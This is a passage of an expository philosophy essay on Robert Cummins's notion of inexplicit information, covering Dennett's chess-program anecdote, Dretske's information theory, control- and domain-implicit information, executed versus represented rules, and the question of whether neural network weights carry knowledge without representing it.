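# Information a system carries without representing it: control structure, task domain and neural network weights

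## What it means to carry information without a symbol

Inexplicit information is information that a system has even though no symbol inside the system stands for it. The philosopher Robert Cummins introduced the term in *Inexplicit Information* (1986), while discussing computer programs. He complained that cognitive science, the study of minds as information processors, had become fixated on what a system stores in memory. He argued that much of a program's behavior depends instead on the order of its steps, the surroundings where it runs, or rules that it carries out without storing them. Artificial neural networks raise the same issue on a much larger scale, since their abilities depend on long lists of numbers, and nobody can read any one of those numbers as a sentence about anything.

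### The chess program

Cummins built his paper around an anecdote from a 1977 essay by Daniel Dennett, reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess-playing program had criticised a rival program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This remark was useful to anyone playing the rival program, because an exposed queen is easy to harass with less valuable pieces. The designer added that one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program did contain representations, but nothing in it meant even roughly "I should get my queen out early".

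The designer's remark is a belief attribution, a claim that something believes a proposition. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it is either true or false. "Snow is white" and its French translation express the same proposition. People routinely attribute beliefs to explain and predict each other's behavior. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, John walks into the kitchen because he wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator.

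Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Language of Thought* (1975) was Dennett's target, had a demanding account of what must be going on inside John for that to be true. He held that the brain has an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar, and that believing snow is white means standing in the right computational relation to a formula in that code which means that snow is white. Dennett took this to require an actual token of the formula, a particular physical occurrence of it, as each printed "queen" on this page is a token of the same word. The chess program was one of his counterexamples. Another was that everybody knows zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has ever formed the thought, and it is implausible that we all worked it out unconsciously in childhood and stored it.

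Cummins agreed with Dennett that we can usefully describe a system by a proposition that no token in it expresses. But he wanted to go further, because Dennett's remark about the queen has two readings. It might mean only that the program behaves as if it had an explicit goal of getting its queen out early. Or it might mean that the program really does contain the information that the queen should come out early, in some sense that helps explain its play, without any symbol for it. Cummins pursued the second reading.

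Both readings predict the same moves, so a player who only wants to beat the program need not choose between them. A programmer who wants to remove the habit must choose, because she has to find and change whatever produces the queen moves. Cummins suspected that Dennett, as an instrumentalist about goals (someone who treats talk of a system's goals as a tool for prediction), might not recognise the distinction at all. That fits with Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of treating a complex system as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them.

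### Explicit representation, and when to look for it

Settling any of this requires a test for what counts as a symbol in the system. Dennett supplied one a few years after the chess essay, and *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience* (O'Brien and Opie, 1999) quotes it in full. A system represents information explicitly if the functionally relevant place in it contains a physically structured object, if that object belongs to a set of elements that have an interpretation, and if the system has some mechanism for reading it. A file on a disk that no program can open would fail the last condition. *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner, 2005) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the material thing, such as a pattern of voltages or ink, from the content, which is what the vehicle conveys. From here on, an explicit representation means a physical structure that is present in the system while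 it runs, has a given content, and can be read by other parts of the system.

The words "while it runs" matter because a system can build representations that do not appear in its program text. Cummins opens his argument by warning against searching that text for representations. The relevant ones are those the system builds or holds in its databases when the program runs. Suppose the chess system, which he names CHESS, has a rule that whenever some circumstance C arises, it should construct the goal of deploying whichever piece currently has the highest rating. The rule does not mention queens or openings. But if CHESS plays in such a way that C regularly arises early in the game, when the queen has the highest rating, it will regularly write the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN into its memory in the opening. A reader who checked only the source code would find nothing about early queen moves and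 might wrongly conclude that CHESS carries this information without representing it.

Cummins calls this case boring. It is a plain instance of explicit representation that happens to surprise the programmer. He admits that programs like this are all too easy to write and that Dennett's real one may well have been of this kind, so he stipulates that, from then on, CHESS never constructs or uses any representation with the content DEPLOY THE QUEEN. The anecdote therefore gives only a description that a program could satisfy, and the argument has to show how one could. Nobody reports having inspected the real program's memory during a game, so the anecdote does not document a real program that carried information without a symbol.

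### Must information be true?

"Carrying information" had a fairly exact meaning in philosophy by 1986, thanks to Fred Dretske, and Cummins borrowed the notion while dropping its central requirement. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from ordinary signals. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals are in the woods, and they would do so if nobody ever looked at them, because the shape of the tracks depends in a lawful way on the animal. He defines the relation with a conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that some thing *s* has the property *F* exactly when

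P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left in the tank if, given the reading, the probability of there being some petrol is 1. Coincidence is not enough. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in and none about a room next door that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading if the other room had been cold.

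Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If the threshold were 0.9, a signal could carry the information that *s* is *F* (probability 0.91) and the information that *s* is *G* (also 0.91) but not that *s* is both, since the probability of both together may be as low as 0.82. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals even though no single link had lost it. If each of two links preserves the facts with probability 0.91, the probability across the whole chain can drop to about 0.83, which is below the threshold. Finally, if a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, nobody can know that a ball drawn blind from it is red, so it would be odd to say that anyone has the information that it is.

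In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske, Patrick Suppes thought it was a mistake to require a probability of exactly 1, but he didn't think this mistake undermined the general plan. The dispute matters for neural networks because most of the statistical regularities they learn have exceptions, so very little inside a network would carry information about the world under Dretske's strict definition.

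Information cannot be false on Dretske's definition, because if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1, then *s* is *F*. Dretske liked this result, and compared misinformation to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Cummins saw much merit in the usage but said that it would not do for his purpose, and the chess example shows why. Getting the queen out early is, as a general policy, bad advice. If it is false that the queen should come out early, then on Dretske's terms nothing can carry the information that it should, and Cummins has no case to analyse. So he lets information be false, which matches usage in computer science. Dretske concedes in *Epistemology and Information* that people in that field count almost anything in a database as information, and that a computer will store, retrieve and use "Paris is the capital of Italy" in exactly the same way as the truth about France. Dretske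 thinks that nobody can build a science of knowledge on that usage, but Cummins was not offering a theory of knowledge.

With Dretske's definition, one can work out what a signal is about from the probabilities alone. If false information is allowed, as in the looser usage, some other fact has to determine which falsehood a system contains, if any. For belief, Dretske's answer was that learning gives certain inner structures the role of carrying a certain piece of information, and that a false belief is an instance of such a structure that fails in that role. Cummins asks what determines the content of descriptions like the one about the queen, but he answers by going through cases and has no comparably general account.

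### Dennett's three styles

The test for explicit representation quoted above is part of a classification in Dennett's paper *Styles of Mental Representation*. Many later writers use this classification alongside Cummins's. It has two main categories besides explicit representation.

Dennett calls information *implicit* when it follows logically from what a system stores explicitly. In an example from Spitzer's *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up. O'Brien and Opie object that an implied fact cannot affect what a system does if the system has no means of deriving it. They put more weight on another of Dennett's categories, *potentially explicit* information, which the system does not currently represent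 but has the machinery to make explicit. The fact about zebras and overcoats presumably belongs in this category.

*Tacit* representation is different because it need not follow from anything in storage. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator that displays 4 when someone types 2 + 2, although it has no list of sums to look the answer up in and no stored axioms to derive it from. It represents the question, the answer and some interim results, but the arithmetic itself is in the way the engineers wired the circuits. Dennett credits the underlying argument to Gilbert Ryle. If using a rule always required consulting another rule about how to use it, nothing would ever get done, so at the bottom there must be a system that simply has the know-how. Even Fodor accepted this, and Steiner notes that defenders of the inner code exempt some of the rules of computation from having to be written in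 it, for fear of the same regress. The remaining dispute is over how much of a mind or a machine works this way.

Taken literally, Cummins's definition of inexplicit information covers everything outside Dennett's explicit category, including Eeyore's ears, because it requires only that no symbolic structure have the content in question. His examples are narrower. They concern information that a system has through executing its program, sometimes only in combination with its surroundings, and none of them depends on the content following from stored premises. These examples are therefore close to that of the calculator. Cummins calls two of his varieties "control-implicit" and "domain-implicit", but neither is implicit in Dennett's sense.

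Philosophers also disagree over whether the calculator represents arithmetic at all. Dennett grudgingly counts tacit representation as a style of representation. Spitzer argues that the calculator does represent arithmetic, because engineers designed its circuitry to contain information about how to do arithmetic, which gives the circuitry that function. On Dretske's later account, representation requires nothing more. Cummins would accept that the circuitry contains the information but would not call it a representation. The dispute is partly about a word, but it also affects what counts as a belief, because Cummins thinks belief requires a representation that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in the light of evidence. Inexplicit information could then never be a belief if it is never a representation. The zebra example is awkward for this strict rule, since most people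 would say they believed that zebras don't wear overcoats before anyone mentioned it.

### Neural networks

CHESS and the calculator are devices whose designers know what each part is for. An artificial neural network is not like that. It consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a *weight*, a number that fixes how strongly one unit influences another. When an input arrives, say the brightness values of a photograph, each unit computes a number of its own, its *activation*, by multiplying the activations it receives by the weights on the connections and adding up the results:

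*a*ⱼ = *f*(Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢ)

Here *a*ᵢ is the activation of a sending unit, *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to unit *j*, and *f* is a simple function, such as one that passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative sum with zero. A unit that receives activations of 1 and 0.5 through weights of 2 and −1 gets a sum of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Each layer passes its results to the next until they reach the output. Each new input produces new activations, but the weights stay the same.

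A network's weights are set by *training* rather than by hand. In the standard method, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the weights start as random numbers. An algorithm called backpropagation compares the network's output for an example with the desired output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. If training goes well, the network also gives good answers for inputs it was not trained on. *Fine-tuning* is further training, usually much shorter, that starts from the weights of an already trained network and adjusts them for a narrower purpose.

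A *language model* is a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It takes in text cut into *tokens*, which here are words or fragments of words, unrelated to the philosophers' tokens. It then gives a probability for each token that could follow. To produce an answer, the computer picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Given "The capital of France is", a decent model assigns a high probability to "Paris".

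The activations of such a network are reasonable candidates for explicit representation of the information about Paris, since they exist at run time and later layers take them as input. In NETtalk, a 1987 network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English, the units between input and output had one characteristic pattern of activity for vowels and another for consonants. But activations are temporary, so whatever lets the network produce the same answer tomorrow must be in the weights. The weights are harder to classify. They are physically present while the network runs, as the run-time test requires, but no single weight is about France, and Steiner points out that one set of connections can store many pieces of knowledge at once, most of them not in use at any given moment. One could see the weights as a vast memory in an unfamiliar notation, or as something more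 like the wiring of the calculator.

Do the weights of a trained network carry most of what it "knows" inexplicitly, in Cummins's sense? If they do, could having information in that way ever amount to believing it?

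## Constructed programs: information in the order of steps and in the surroundings

Cummins makes his case with several invented programs, and starts with a machine much simpler than CHESS.

### The circuit tester

Suppose a system that looks for faults in electronic circuits checks the power supply first, and goes on to the capacitors only after the supply has passed. Cummins says that when the system reaches the instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS, it has the information that the power supply is OK, since it could not otherwise be executing this instruction. Its memory need not contain anything that means "the power supply is OK". This is control-implicit information, which a system has because its processing could reach the current step only if some condition held.

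Another programmer might have used a stored note instead, making the machine write SUPPLY OK into memory after the first check and read that entry before testing the capacitors. Both machines would test the same components in the same order and reach the same verdicts. The note becomes useful when another part of the program, such as a routine that prints a report at the end, must use the result of the supply check but can be reached by other routes through the program.

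Cummins describes the check as if it never made mistakes. Suppose instead that 80% of supplies are good, and that the check passes every good supply but also wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. Of 1,000 circuits, 800 have good supplies and all of these pass. Of the 200 bad ones, 10 pass. The machine therefore reaches the capacitor step on 810 circuits, and

P(good supply | capacitor step) = 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05) = 0.80 / 0.81 ≈ 0.988.

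Reaching the step raises the probability of a good supply from 0.8 to about 0.988, but Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1. Cummins writes that the machine is in a state that carries the information in Dretske's sense, which is true only if the check never passes a bad supply. In Cummins's own looser usage, the machine has the information for all 810 circuits, and that information is false for 10 of them.

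Suppose the programmer adds a shortcut that takes a technician in a hurry straight to the capacitors. If half of all visits to the capacitor step come by the shortcut, and 80% of the supplies on those visits are good, the probability of a good supply at that step falls to 0.5 × 0.988 + 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 0.894. The share of bad supplies rises from about 1.2% to about 10.6%. The instruction CHECK THE CAPACITORS and its place in the program are unchanged, and the machine carries it out exactly as before. Finding the change in probability requires examining every route to that step, not just the step itself.

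Computer scientists had a formal version of this point almost two decades before Cummins. In *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, Floyd (1967) set out a way of proving that a program does what it should. He drew the program as a flowchart and attached to each connection between commands a proposition that must hold whenever control passes along it. The proof shows, for each command, that if the proposition on the way in is true, the one on the way out will be true as well. Where two routes merge, with *P*₁ true on one and *P*₂ on the other, the connection after the merger may carry only what follows from "*P*₁ or *P*₂". In the tester, *P*₁ is "the supply has passed" and *P*₂ is "the technician took the shortcut". Since "*P*₁ or *P*₂" does not imply *P*₁, the connection after the merger cannot carry "the supply has passed". Floyd's propositions are for the person doing the proof, and the program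 can run without containing any of them.

A later example avoids the complication of unreliable measurements. In *Meaning and Mental Representation*, Cummins (1989) describes a word processor that searches a text for a target word. If the word is "queen", the routine compares the current character with "u" only when the previous character was a "q". While it makes that comparison, its state of control carries the information, with probability 1, that the last character matched. A programmer could instead have used a variable to count the letters matched so far, and its value would explicitly represent the progress of the search. Both routines find the same words, so a user watching the screen could not tell whether the information was explicit.

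A computer's program counter does not explicitly represent that the supply has passed. The program counter is a processor register that holds the address of the next instruction, say 412. It is a physical structure, it exists at run time, and the hardware reads it, but an explicit representation must also have the content in question, and the register's content is an address. The processor uses that address only to fetch an instruction. An engineer who knows the program can infer from it that the supply has passed, much as someone who knows the local postman can infer from a clock showing noon that the mail has arrived.

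### Directions to a house

We can work out what information a step in the circuit tester carries by studying the program and the reliability of its checks. Cummins thinks this is rarely enough, because the information we credit to a system nearly always lies partly in its environment. Domain-implicit information is information that a procedure carries only in combination with the surroundings in which someone or something follows it.

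Cummins's example is a set of directions from a visitor's house to his own. The directions use only lefts, rights, and counts of intersections and houses, and never mention an address. The visitor can follow them without thinking anything like "Cummins lives at location L."

Suppose the visitor starts at (0, 0), facing north, in a town with streets at every whole number in both directions. Her directions are to go north to the second intersection, turn right and go one block. She passes (0, 1), turns at (0, 2) and arrives at (1, 2), where Cummins lives. If the town then opens a new east-west street at y = 1.5, the second intersection becomes (0, 1.5), and the same directions from the same starting point take her to (1, 1.5).

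Cummins calls it "seriously mistaken" to suppose that the location must follow from the directions plus the starting address, and the two towns show why. A conclusion follows from some premises only if it is true in every situation where they are all true. The directions and the starting address are the same in both towns but the endpoint differs, so they cannot entail either endpoint. Deriving the location would also require the map. The visitor can find out where the directions lead by walking, or by tracing the route on a sufficiently detailed map, which amounts to executing them on paper.

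According to Cummins, someone holding directions to his house and to Paul's could not even tell whether the two men live in the same place. Suppose the directions to Paul's are to turn right, go one block, turn left and go to the second intersection. In the original town, both routes end at (1, 2), so the men share a house. Now suppose the new street at height 1.5 begins one block east of the visitor's starting point and runs east. She does not meet it on her way to Cummins's house, so she still arrives at (1, 2). On her way to Paul's, she reaches it at (1, 1.5), counts it as the second intersection and stops. The same two sets of directions now lead to different houses.

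The directions can also be wrong. Cummins says that a visitor who follows them and ends up at the bus depot has every right to complain about the information he gave her. An instruction such as "turn right" is neither true nor false, but he gave her the sheet as a way to his house. It is therefore right in a given town if the route there ends where he lives. After the new street opens at (0, 1.5), the sheet leads to (1, 1.5) while he still lives at (1, 2), so it has become wrong even though its wording has not changed.

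This works as long as the surroundings are fairly regular, even if they aren't permanent. Cummins imagines using parked cars as landmarks. The visitor seldom leaves before seven, and most of the neighbors are home by six-thirty and park in front of their houses, so she usually arrives, though she occasionally ends up at the deli. In the 1989 book, the landmarks are a barn and a blue van that is always in a certain alley after five o'clock, and he relies on the van just as he relies on the barn staying put. He also writes there that, given the terrain, a system executing the directions does "know where Cummins lives". He had reason to put those words in quotation marks, since in 1986 he had denied that information of this sort functions anything like knowledge or belief.

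### Two ways to bring the queen out early

Both kinds of information could produce the habit that Dennett's acquaintance complained about, bringing the queen out early. In the control version, CHESS considers its pieces in order of value, starting with the pawns, and turns to a more valuable piece only if it has found no acceptable move with a less valuable one. Cummins admits that this would be a very bad way to build a chess program, but it seems like a good way to keep the queen at home. The queen comes out early because of the routine that scores moves, whose programmer had the middle game and endgame in mind and gave a lot of weight to aggressiveness.

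Suppose a move needs 10 points to be acceptable. In the middle game, a knight move that attacks something might score 14, and the search stops there. On the fourth move of the game, the best pawn move scores 5, the best knight move scores 7, and no bishop or rook move scores higher. Control then passes to the queen, which can threaten a pawn for 11 points, so the program plays that move.

When CHESS starts to consider queen moves, its state of control carries the information that no lesser piece has an acceptable move. Cummins says that passing control at this point amounts to assuming that the other moves are not aggressive enough, and that the program makes this assumption much too early in the game. He claims only that the case "comes close to fitting Dennett's original description". The fit is inexact because the information concerns the lesser pieces in the current position, while the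 designer's remark was about a general policy. Connecting the two requires the further fact that openings regularly offer few aggressive moves, which is a fact about chess and appears nowhere in the program. So even this version depends partly on the program's surroundings.

In the other version, CHESS has a set of mediocre tactics for gaining early control of the center of the board. Good opponents can frustrate these tactics, and really good ones can then draw the queen out, because CHESS can only protect its knights by moving it. The opponents' play has the same role here as the streets. It varies from game to game, but good players tend to respond to the same tactics in similar ways, so the queen typically comes out early.

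One could tell the two versions apart by having CHESS play a beginner. In the control version, the queen should still come out, because the low scores come from the lack of aggressive moves in the opening. In the other version, the queen would probably stay at home, because a beginner would not know how to frustrate the tactics. A programmer would repair the control version by putting less weight on aggressiveness in the opening, and the other by writing better tactics for the center. Neither version contains a line about early queen moves that she could delete.

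Cummins thinks the designer's remark is wrong about the version with the skilled opponents. Neither the programmer nor the machine thinks that the queen should come out early, either as a general policy or when making a move. The queen comes out early by accident, through a combination of tactics that have nothing to do with the queen and opponents who have plans for it. If anyone has the goal of getting the queen out, he says, it is the opponent. He still insists that the flaw is in the program, in the same way that the location of his house is in the directions.

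He may be too quick to rule out a momentary thought. A chess program normally has to record a particular move to score and play it, and a record such as "queen to h5" is close to DEPLOY THE QUEEN. But such a program can easily lack any representation of the general policy.

The comparison with the directions is also weaker than Cummins suggests. He wrote the directions to get people to his house, and without that purpose they could not have been wrong. Nobody wrote the tactics to bring the queen out. We know only that the queen *does* come out early against good players, so it is hard to see why the tactics should carry the bad advice that it *should*. CHESS also regularly loses to good players, and nobody would say that it carries the advice that it should lose. The control version avoids this difficulty because the programmer did intend CHESS to turn to the queen when no other piece had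 an acceptable move.

### From invented programs to real ones

Cummins invented these programs, so they can show that programs like this are possible and what the information would explain in them, but not how often real systems work this way.

Cummins says that control-implicit information is ubiquitous in almost every computer program. Floyd's method supports this claim, at least for programs that consist of explicit steps. Floyd showed that if a programmer supplies propositions for the entrances of a flowchart and for at least one connection in every loop, one can extend them to all the other connections. Nearly every step in an ordinary program therefore has a proposition that is true whenever control reaches it. That proposition may be as trivial as "*n* is a positive integer", so Floyd's result does not settle how much of a program's performance depends on control-implicit information.

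The best evidence for information in the surroundings comes from particular cases, such as the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the accident to the units that measured the rocket's orientation and movement, whose software was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One function computed a number related to horizontal velocity and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might cause an error in operations of this kind. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, because they judged that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small.

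Ariane 5 reaches considerably higher horizontal velocities early in flight than Ariane 4 did. As a result, a function that served no purpose after lift-off produced a number too large for its variable, which shut down the inertial reference unit. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had just failed for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to an extreme position.

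The board found no justification in the source code itself for leaving the variable unprotected, and the specification for the units did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. In Cummins's terms, the unguarded conversion carried the information that the value would stay within its limit, but only in combination with the trajectories that Ariane 4 flew. The software failed on the new rocket, as the directions failed with the new street, because its surroundings had changed. We know far more about this failure than about Dennett's chess program, because the board recovered the units, read out their memory and reproduced the failure in simulation. But this is a single accident, and boards of inquiry don't investigate software that depends on its surroundings in the same way and keeps working, so we can't infer much from such cases about how common this dependence is.

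The 1986 paper has only one more variety of unstated information, the rules that a system executes without storing them. Cummins's 1989 list adds content implicit in the *form* of a representation and content implicit in its *medium*. Multiplication on paper is the example for form. To work out 22 × 64, one multiplies 22 by 4 to get 88, then multiplies 22 by 6 to get 132 and writes it one column further to the left, so that it counts as 1,320. The sum is 1,408. This works because moving a number one column to the left in our notation multiplies it by ten, and nobody has to write that down. The method fails for the same problem in Roman numerals, XXII × LXIV, because that notation does not contain the information the method uses.

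In the example about the medium, a person has to decide whether two drawings show the same figure. If each is on a transparent sheet, the person can lay one sheet over the other and rotate it until the lines match or clearly won't. Because the sheet is rigid, the parts of the drawing keep their relative positions as it turns, so the person doesn't have to keep track of the distances between them, as they would if the sheet were stretchy rubber. Both examples have explicit representations, the numerals and the drawings, and the additional information lies in how people write or make them.

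### Is the information only in the observer's mind?

An observer must know the tester's program to infer from the capacitor step that the supply has passed, and must know the streets to say where the directions lead. A critic may conclude that the information exists only in the observer's head, because the tester cannot report on the supply and may be unable to use the fact anywhere else.

Work on networks of computers provides a reply. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, define what it is for a processor to "know" something without assuming that it stores any sentence. They consider all the possible runs of a system, meaning all the ways in which its execution could go. At each moment *t* of a run *r*, processor *i* has a view, *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*), which might be its complete history, the contents of its memory, or just the position of its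 program counter. Then

processor *i* knows φ at (*r*, *t*) if and only if φ is true at every (*r*′, *t*′) where *v*(*i*, *r*′, *t*′) = *v*(*i*, *r*, *t*).

In words, the processor knows whatever is true in every situation that it cannot distinguish from the present one. If the view is the program counter, the tester at the capacitor step knows that the supply has passed exactly if no possible run reaches that step without a pass. Halpern and Moses say that a processor need not be aware of such knowledge or perform any computation to obtain it. The machine also has this knowledge whether or not anyone else has worked it out. Once the shortcut exists, the tester can reach the same view with or without a pass, so it no longer knows that the supply has passed.

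The critic has a point about the definition's inputs. Halpern and Moses deny that there is a unique correct account of what a processor knows, and they leave the choice of view to the application. Someone also has to decide which runs count as possible. If we include runs in which an engineer uses a debugging tool to force the machine to the capacitor step, the knowledge disappears. The probabilities of 0.988 and 0.894 likewise depend on which visits we count. But an engineer who wants to predict the machine's mistakes has to count the routes the machine will actually take.

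Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, objected to the prevailing idea that a machine knows a fact only if it encodes the fact as a sentence or can derive it from other encoded sentences. He analysed knowledge as a relation between the state of a machine and the state of its environment over time, and used logic as a language for the analyst. He and Leslie Kaelbling later compiled logical specifications into digital machines. The survey entry *Rosenschein and Kaelbling* describes these machines as containing no symbolic expressions, although the theory specifies what information their states carry. The designers decide what information the states should carry before the circuit exists, so an observer is hardly reading it into the finished machine.

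A harder problem is that this sort of information may be too easy to have. Halpern and Moses point out that even a processor whose view never changes "knows" every fact that is true at all points of the system. Dretske's definition excludes these cases by requiring that the fact be less than certain without the signal. The capacitor step meets that requirement because it raises the probability of a good supply from 0.8.

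But this doesn't exclude everything that obeys a law of nature. In *The Explanation of Cognition*, Searle (1997) gives the example of a stone falling off a cliff. We could describe it as computing the distance *s* = ½*gt*², and if the stone processes information, he says, then everything does. The stone can even satisfy Dretske's definition. After two seconds it has fallen about 19.6 metres, ignoring air resistance, so its distance from the top carries the information that it left two seconds ago. Searle reports the usual answer that the stone has no representations for a computation to work on. Cummins cannot rely on that answer alone, because he wants to allow for information that nothing represents. He himself compares how CHESS executes a rule to how a rubber band does.

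A better answer is that the success of a later step depends on the information carried by the order of the steps. The tester's verdicts about capacitors are useful only if the supply works. With the supply check in place, one in 81 of the circuits that reach the capacitor step has a bad supply. Without it, one in five would, and the tester would presumably report many healthy capacitors as faulty. Nothing later in the stone's fall succeeds or fails depending on when it left the cliff. This answer does rely on a standard of success, which comes from what people built the tester to do.

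Searle would still not be satisfied, because he requires the content itself to be among the causes of the behavior. He drives on the left in Britain because he follows the rule "drive on the left". The rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the center line" would predict the same driving in a British car, but he isn't following that rule. The tester's information probably doesn't meet this standard. The machine moves on to the capacitors because a measurement came out a certain way and a branch in the program responded to it, and one can describe this without mentioning information about the supply.

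Cummins could grant this and say that he is explaining something else. The measurement and the branch fully explain why the machine checked the capacitors just then, but to explain why its verdicts on capacitors are usually right, we have to mention that the supply is usually good when it gives them. Similarly, the location of Cummins's house helps explain why people who follow his directions find him at home. It is much less clear what remains to be explained about the queen that skilled opponents draw out. The tactics and the opponents' replies already account for its early appearance, and we learn nothing more by adding that the program contains the information that the queen should come out early. Of Cummins's examples, this one gives the least support to his claim that every type of inexplicit information he discusses has an essential explanatory role.

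## Constructed programs: rules that are executed but not represented

A programmer could also write the bad advice about the queen directly into CHESS as an instruction. This would be an example of the remaining kind of inexplicit information in Cummins's paper, which depends on the difference between representing a rule and executing it. A system holds a *represented rule* in its memory, where it can consult it. It follows an *executed rule*, or *instruction*, because someone built or programmed it to, without having the rule among its data.

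AI researchers had argued over whether to give machines knowledge as procedures or as declarative statements, and had decided that the choice depended on what was convenient for the task. In 1976 Drew McDermott told them never to discuss the question again. Cummins knew he was reopening the argument, but he thought the choice also affects what a machine knows.

### The repair system FIXIT

His example is FIXIT, an invented expert system (a program meant to match a human expert's performance) that diagnoses faults in appliances. Programmers write such systems as *productions*, rules of the form IF C THEN A. Whenever something in the program's working memory matches the condition C, the program performs the action A. If several conditions match at once, a simple routine chooses between them. FIXIT would probably have this rule:

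(R) IF APPLIANCE DOESN'T START THEN FIND OUT IF IT IS PLUGGED IN.

Most of us, Cummins thinks, have no such rule. We begin with the goal of starting the appliance and a belief:

(B) If the appliance isn't plugged in, then it won't start.

(B) doesn't prescribe any action. Nor does (B) imply that a toaster that won't start is unplugged, since a blown fuse would have the same effect. The novice has to reason back from her goal. She wants the toaster to start, and it will start only if it is plugged in, so she should find out whether it is. An expert with (R) looks at the plug without going through this reasoning. In Cummins's terms, a system with access to (R) knows what to do, while a system with (B) has to figure it out.

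He expects the system with (B) to be slower, because it has to make inferences that the other doesn't. He also expects the two to make different kinds of errors, though he gives no examples. If a cordless drill stopped working, a system with (R) might waste time looking for a plug, unless somebody had written in an exception. A system with (B) could work out that (B) isn't true of cordless drills. But it might fail to recall (B) when it mattered, or conclude too quickly that the toaster must be unplugged.

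Cummins denies that (R) and (B) are the same knowledge in two forms, which was the usual view. A simple example supports him. Suppose someone wants to clean a blender's blades and needs to be sure it won't start. She can infer from (B) that she should unplug it, but (R) doesn't help her, because it applies only to appliances that don't start.

So far FIXIT has had (R) in its memory. As Cummins remarks in a footnote, a machine does not follow a rule just because the rule is in its memory, since something must also pass control to the rule. FIXIT therefore needs a further instruction, such as "find a stored rule whose condition matches the situation, and do what it requires". Alternatively, (R) itself can be part of the program. FIXIT then checks the plug without looking anything up, and (R) is not among its data.

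Even that version has to represent something, because otherwise (R) would keep matching for as long as the appliance didn't work. Cummins suggests having the program write PLUG CHECKED into memory and apply the rule only when that entry is missing. The program would then represent the fact that it had checked the plug, but not the rule that led it to do so.

### A rule about the queen

CHESS now contains the instruction IF IT IS EARLY IN THE GAME THEN DEPLOY THE QUEEN. Its programmer evidently believed that this was good policy, and CHESS plays as if it believed so too. But Cummins thinks we should resist saying that CHESS believes this, because the rule fails two conditions for belief. The first is *premise availability*, the system's ability to use the content as a premise in its reasoning, and the second is *evidential assessment*, its ability to test and revise the content in the light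 of evidence. He presents these, along with the existence of a representation in the system, as necessary conditions for belief, without claiming that they are sufficient.

CHESS does represent the position of the pieces. After each of the opponent's moves, another instruction makes CHESS create and store a representation of the new position. If that representation shows an enemy bishop in line with its undefended knight, CHESS can infer that it may lose the knight. Cummins adds that evidence can also affect such representations, if CHESS is a program that learns.

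CHESS follows a rule of bringing its queen out early, but it does not represent that rule. Suppose its records show that it lost 70 of the last 100 games in which its queen came out before the sixth move. A person who believed in early queen moves would have a reason to reconsider. CHESS has the records, but without a representation of the rule, it cannot treat them as evidence against the rule. It also cannot use the rule to predict what an identical program would do as its opponent.

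According to Cummins, CHESS represents the rule only in the "degenerate sense" in which a rubber band represents IF PULLED THEN STRETCH. Executing the rule is just being disposed to bring the queen out early. The comparison is fair insofar as neither has a rule to consult. But the rubber band responds to a pull, whereas CHESS responds to its own stored entry about the stage of the game. If a fault made that entry read EARLY on move 30, CHESS would bring its queen out on move 30.

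Human vision seems to follow rules that it does not explicitly represent. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, points out that a flat image on the retina is compatible with indefinitely many three-dimensional scenes, yet we usually see just one, and usually the right one. The visual system behaves as though it assumed, for example, that light normally comes from above and that most surfaces are smooth. He writes that nobody believes it represents these assumptions explicitly. They are implicit in its structure, because it only tries interpretations that fit them.

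### Does CHESS know how?

People often reply that CHESS has procedural knowledge: it may not know *that* the queen should come out early, but it knows *how* to play in accordance with the rule. Cummins concedes that ordinary usage lets us talk this way about cognitive systems, but we don't say that a rubber band knows how to stretch when pulled. He would reserve "procedural knowledge" for a system that has a rule like (R) in its memory. Rules that a system merely executes cannot serve as premises or be tested against evidence, because the system does not represent them.

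This reply doesn't settle much, because there may be a good reason to say that CHESS knows how and the rubber band does not that has nothing to do with stored rules. *Consciousness, Context, and Know How* offers one. Imagine a dancer who performs a piece of his own that happens to match, move for move, Gray's "Elegy" in semaphore. He is able to produce the semaphore version, but he doesn't know how to perform it, because nothing would lead him to make those movements if someone asked for the poem. On this account, know-how is a reliable link between an ability, some represented knowledge and the circumstances that call for the ability, and it doesn't require an explicit representation of the rules. CHESS arguably has such a link, since it represents the stage of the game and acts on it, and a rubber band does not.

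If that is right, one can grant CHESS some know-how without granting it any belief about queens. Cummins could no longer use the word "knowledge" for one purpose, but this would not affect his two conditions.

### Who reads the program file?

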